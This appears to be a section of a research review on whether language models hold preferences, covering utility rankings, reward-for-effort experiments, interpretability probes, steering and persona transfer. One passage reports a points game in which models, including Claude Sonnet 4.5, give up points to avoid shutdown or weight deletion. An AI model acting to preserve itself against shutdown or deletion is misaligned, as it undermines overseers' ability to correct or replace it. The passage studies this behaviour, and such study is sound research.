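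The Qwen and Olmo results show that two assistants from the same base model can have very different μ-decisiveness scores, but not whether either assistant is more coherent than the base model. The natural next step would be to score the mid-trained Olmo 3 checkpoint and each later stage on the same pairs, in both orders, measuring both μ-decisiveness and accuracy on held-out pairs. If accuracy were already high at the mid-trained checkpoint and only μ-decisiveness rose afterwards, post-training would have strengthened a ranking that the base model had already learned. If both were low at that checkpoint, the researchers would still need to check how much probability the base model gave to the two letters before concluding that it had no ranking.

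## Tests beyond fit: behaviour and internal representations

If a model's ranking is a preference, it should predict what the model does in other tasks. It should also correspond to a representation inside the network, and altering that representation should change the model's choices. Researchers have tested both predictions almost entirely on post-trained models, so the results below are about assistants except where we mention a base model.

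### Do models work harder for what they prefer?

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* offered seven models rewards for good work, using outcomes the models had ranked highly. The rankings were very orderly. They predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%, and saving more people of a given religion or more animals of a given species nearly always had a higher utility than saving fewer.

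The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In each of 8,400 comparisons, a model wrote one entry for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other models judged the entries without seeing the outcomes. The researchers also varied the prompt in three other ways to check that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could detect the difference.

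| First prompt | Second prompt | Wins for the first, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked reward | Low-ranked reward | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a maximum effort | No such instruction | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause as the reward | No reward | 40.5% |

The preferred reward made no reliable difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. This held even when the gap in utility was larger or the models could reason before writing their essays. Three of the four lists of rewards consisted of lives saved, so even a low-ranked reward was usually good. But the models wrote no better when offered the chance to save 1,000 people than when nothing was at stake.

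The result for harmful causes shows that a stated consequence can affect the quality of a model's work, at least when the consequence is bad enough. The researchers did not use the models' own rankings to choose these causes, but picked ones that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. The effect could be a real aversion to harm or a weak form of refusal.

We also doubt that the null result rules out preferences in these models. Developers train assistants to do a task well whatever its purpose, and a conscientious civil servant may work equally hard for policies she likes and dislikes. The experiment does show that a utility function can predict a model's choices well without predicting its effort.

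### Advice, refusals and accuracy

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of behaviour with the same rankings of 72 possible donation recipients. They asked five unnamed frontier models to compare the recipients in pairs, then to put half of them in order in a single list. Rankings from the two methods had correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

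When a user asked which of two recipients to support, the models' recommendations correlated with their earlier preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. However, "Which should I donate to?" is almost the same question as "Which do you prefer?", and a model that had only learned the recipients' reputations would give matching answers to both.

Refusals are a little more informative, because nobody asked the models to express a ranking by refusing. All five refused more often when the choice involved recipients they ranked lower, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. However, the low-ranked recipients may have been the most controversial ones, and developers might have trained the models not to endorse those.

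The links were much weaker when the models were doing tasks. Slama and colleagues gave them yes-or-no questions about short passages and told them that correct answers would earn money for a named recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred. In one of these, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred. Another model tended to be less accurate for recipients it preferred, and two showed no clear effect. The researchers found no significant effect on tasks that required tools, such as web research and hacking challenges, but they had too few runs to detect a small one.

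Slama and colleagues think their results probably reflect associations learned in training rather than deliberate pursuit of goals. They also suggest that training for helpfulness may suppress preferences. If so, a base model, which has had no such training, might show larger effects. But its accuracy could also change because a recipient's name suggests a different kind of document, with a more or less careful author.

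Answers to preference questions may also fail to predict behaviour in games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated how much weight models give to a partner's payoff and to the environment. Both weights seemed higher when the models answered standard preference questions than when they played strategic games.

### Giving up points to avoid a penalty

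*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) tested whether eight assistants would give up points in a game to avoid something a model might dislike. The model picks 1, 2 or 3 and earns that many points, which the prompt tells it to maximise. Picking 3 also brings a penalty, such as a period of shutdown or a chance of having its weights deleted, with its severity set from 0 to 10. (In one version, picking 2 brings free time instead.) A model that cares about both points and shutdown should pick 3 when the penalty is trivial and stop picking it once the penalty is severe enough.

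Each model answered 50 times at each of the 11 levels. Mikaelson and colleagues found meaningful coherence in only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and category. The model's choices changed gradually in one of these and switched abruptly in the other four. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped picking 3 once the chance of deletion reached 50%. They classed 17 of the other 43 combinations as weak trade-offs and 26 as no trade-off.

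The other 43 combinations did not necessarily contain contradictory preferences. In 14 of the 26 with no trade-off, the model's choices did not vary at all with the penalty. A model that always takes the three points is consistent, and it may be following the stated goal. The classification also shares a weakness with strict monotonicity, because one reversal between levels keeps a combination out of the two highest grades. When the penalty was a loss of capabilities, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of choosing its usual option varied by 100 percentage points, but the combination still counted as weak.

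Mikaelson and colleagues suggest repeating the test on weights from before safety training, which might reveal preferences that this training hides. But with a base model, it may be unclear who "you" is in "your weights will be deleted". The document could be addressed to a chatbot in a story or a person playing a strange game. If the model avoided the penalty, the most natural interpretation would be that this character wanted to survive.

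### A probe that follows the persona

Behaviour alone may never show whether a preference caused a choice, so some researchers have looked inside the network. Gilg and colleagues trained probes to predict task utilities, drawing on a pool of 6,000 tasks that ranged from mathematics problems to harmful requests. Each probe took as input the model's activity at the end of a message containing a single task, so it had no information about any alternative.

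On new tasks, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the fitted utilities was 0.87 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.94 for Qwen 3.5 122B. It was still 0.83 and 0.87 on topics left out of the probe's training, so the probe had learned more than which topics each model prefers.

They next prompted Gemma to play six characters, including a mathematician, a slacker and the evil character described earlier. The evil character's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with those of the Assistant, Gemma's default persona. A probe that only predicted what the Assistant likes should therefore have a slightly negative correlation with the evil character's utilities. But when the probe trained on the Assistant was applied to Gemma's activity under the evil prompt, the correlation was +0.24. For all 42 pairs of training and test personas, the probe's predictions correlated more strongly with the test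 persona's utilities than the training persona's utilities did.

The transfer is real but limited, since a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the evil character's utilities. Probes also stayed strongly biased towards the character they were trained on. When Gilg and colleagues applied probes trained on one of the six characters to another, the probes' outputs had an average correlation of 0.67 with the training character's utilities and only 0.43 with those of the character whose activity they were reading.

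Transfer was mixed when the character came from training rather than a prompt. It worked to some extent for 11 character-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, but was close to zero between the ordinary Qwen assistant and a version trained to be a sadist.

### Changing the choice from inside

The probe's weights define a direction in the network's activity along which the predicted utility rises. Steering shifts the activity along such a direction while the model runs. Gilg and colleagues added the direction while Gemma processed one task and subtracted it while Gemma processed the other. Gemma chose the steered task between about 1% and 99% of the time, depending on the strength and sign of the change. Random directions of the same size had no effect.

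Steering also worked for all six characters, and could make the evil character choose a helpful task, so the direction probably does more than strengthen obedience to the persona prompt. In free writing, steering made the evil character more evil but left the Assistant's evilness at the bottom of the scale, so the direction's effect depends on the character.

Removing the direction left Gemma's choice unchanged in 98% to 99% of pairs, and removing a random direction changed more choices. In Qwen, where the probe was more accurate, steering moved choices by only about 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. A probe can evidently detect a preference in activity that the model does not need to make its choice. Gilg and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that the calculation is spread over many directions, so removing any one of them has little effect.

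*Same Outcome, Different Readout* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in models moving through a text maze, where an unavoidable wind would carry them to a reward or a penalty. In Qwen3-4B, adding a direction that separated good outcomes from bad ones changed 3.8% of moves, while comparable directions changed at most 1%. But removing that direction hardly reduced the difference between the model's moves after good news and after bad news.

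Removing such directions at three layers reduced that difference by 2% before reinforcement learning in the maze and by 19% after it. The training seems to have made the model rely more on a signal it already had. Li and colleagues call the earlier checkpoint the "base model", but it is instruction-tuned. Steering shows what researchers can make a model do, while removal is a better guide to what the model normally relies on. A fitted utility would have much stronger support if steering and removal both changed the model's choices.

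### Shared machinery or a description of the character?

A preference direction that works across personas has two main interpretations. On the machinery reading, the network uses the same evaluative mechanism to turn every persona's tastes into choices, even though those tastes differ. On the description reading, the network represents what the current character favours, much as it might represent the character's age or mood, and uses this to write what the character would do.

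Much of the evidence fits both explanations, since each predicts that the probe's ratings will change with the character, that some information will transfer, and that steering will change choices. Their predictions should differ more clearly for characters who are not making the choice. A network that describes characters needs to represent what David wants even while Linda is speaking, whereas a mechanism for making choices is less likely to respond to a bystander's tastes.

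*The Value Axis* (2026) offers some support for the machinery reading. It identifies a direction that reflects whether a model is on the right track, and reports that it behaves consistently in mathematics, coding and other settings. When preference tuning taught models to favour a particular word, such as "grapefruit", the word's value on this axis rose. This signal looks like a mechanism because many tasks share it and training can adjust it. But it may concern confidence more than desire, and it isn't clear that this is the same direction Gilg and colleagues found.

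We lean towards the description reading for base models, because pretraining encourages a network to represent characters' desires but not to have its own. If this is right, a successful probe on a base model would be evidence of a preference in the persona. Even on the machinery reading, the network would not have preferences of its own. Gilg and colleagues looked for underlying preferences that stay constant across personas and found no clear sign of any.

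The direction might also just make a task more prominent, so that the model is more likely to write about it. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled out every explanation like this. The control suggested earlier would help here. If raising a task's score also made the model name it as the one to avoid, the direction would represent prominence rather than liking.

### A causal test on a base checkpoint

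Gilg and colleagues report no base-model results, but *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) includes one. Berg and Kaiser took short first-person passages about states such as contentment and dread, and subtracted a model's average activity on the unpleasant passages from its average on the pleasant ones. They then removed variation that also appears in neutral text to get a direction for valence, meaning how good or bad a state is.

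In the main test, a conversation describes two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. The researchers add the direction only while the model processes the turns about one zone. They then switch it off and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two names when it has to choose between them. The text is the same in every condition, so any effect must come from the stored results of the earlier processing.

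Five of the seven assistants showed a robust effect, leaning towards a zone after positive steering and away from it after negative steering. Berg and Kaiser then compared checkpoints of OLMo 2 32B. The effect was nearly absent in the base model and small after instruction tuning, and it emerged mainly during preference tuning.

This is the most direct evidence we have found that a base model lacks a link between an internal "good" signal and choice. But it comes from only one base model, and the state was artificial, so we can't infer from it what causes a base model's choices between a kayak and a mug. The test is also formatted as a chat that ends with an instruction to name a zone, which may put the base model at a disadvantage. We could check this by testing whether the base model favours a zone whose visible descriptions are more pleasant.

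Even in assistants, the effect may not mean that they care how they feel. It was about the same size when the passages described another person's visit, and it was equally present in predictions about where a third person would go. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the network seems to represent the state as a property of the zone. This fits the description reading better than the idea that the network remembers feeling good there.

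A base model may still contain the information that later guides an assistant's choices. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) reports that pretrained models already encode preference information, which probes can use to label examples for fine-tuning. But a model can encode which of two answers people would like without preferring that answer itself. For the same reason, a probe on a base model that predicted an *assistant's* utilities would be weak evidence that the base model has preferences. A better test would train the probe on the base model's own choices and then change the persona.

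### Which tests could a base model take?

For these tests to be meaningful, a base model's choices must depend on the content of the options. Liu and colleagues took the most probable answer from three base models and found that it was the first option for at least 94.9% of questions in every set. They decline to interpret these answers as values. Converting the models' exact probabilities to log-odds and averaging them over both option orders might still reveal a ranking, which any probe would need for training.

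Probing, steering and removal need only access to the weights, but other tests need an agent that acts. Wang and colleagues, for instance, make a model start on the task it chooses, so that the choice has a consequence. A base model might name one task and then continue with something else. It could learn the format from example conversations, but it would also learn from them what sort of character is acting, and any preference might then belong to that character.

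| Test | Does it need an agent? | Result in favour of a preference | Result against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a probe on the base model's choices, then change the persona | No | The probe's ratings follow the new persona's choices, which suggests a preference in the persona | The choices change but the ratings do not, so the probe may be reading something like price |
| Steer along the probe's direction, then remove it | No | Both change the choices, and steering has the opposite effect when the question is what to avoid | Steering makes an option more likely to appear whatever the question |
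| Continue a story in which a coin decides between two outcomes | No | The coin favours outcomes the model ranks highly, whoever is speaking, which suggests a leaning in the network | The coin lands evenly, so the ranking may appear only when a character is choosing |
| Play the points game | Partly, because someone must be "you" | The model gives up points as the penalty grows, and does so for several kinds of penalty | The model reacts to the word "deleted" even when the chance of deletion is zero |
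| Offer rewards for good work, or have the model carry out its choice | Yes | Behaviour follows the agent's own ranking more closely than a typical person's | Behaviour ignores the ranking, although instructions can change it |

The coin test is the most direct test of whether the network itself has a preference. A fairer version than the one described earlier would use outcomes from the top and bottom of the base model's own ranking. It would also include stories in which a happy ending would be out of place, since a base model could favour good outcomes only because stories often end well.
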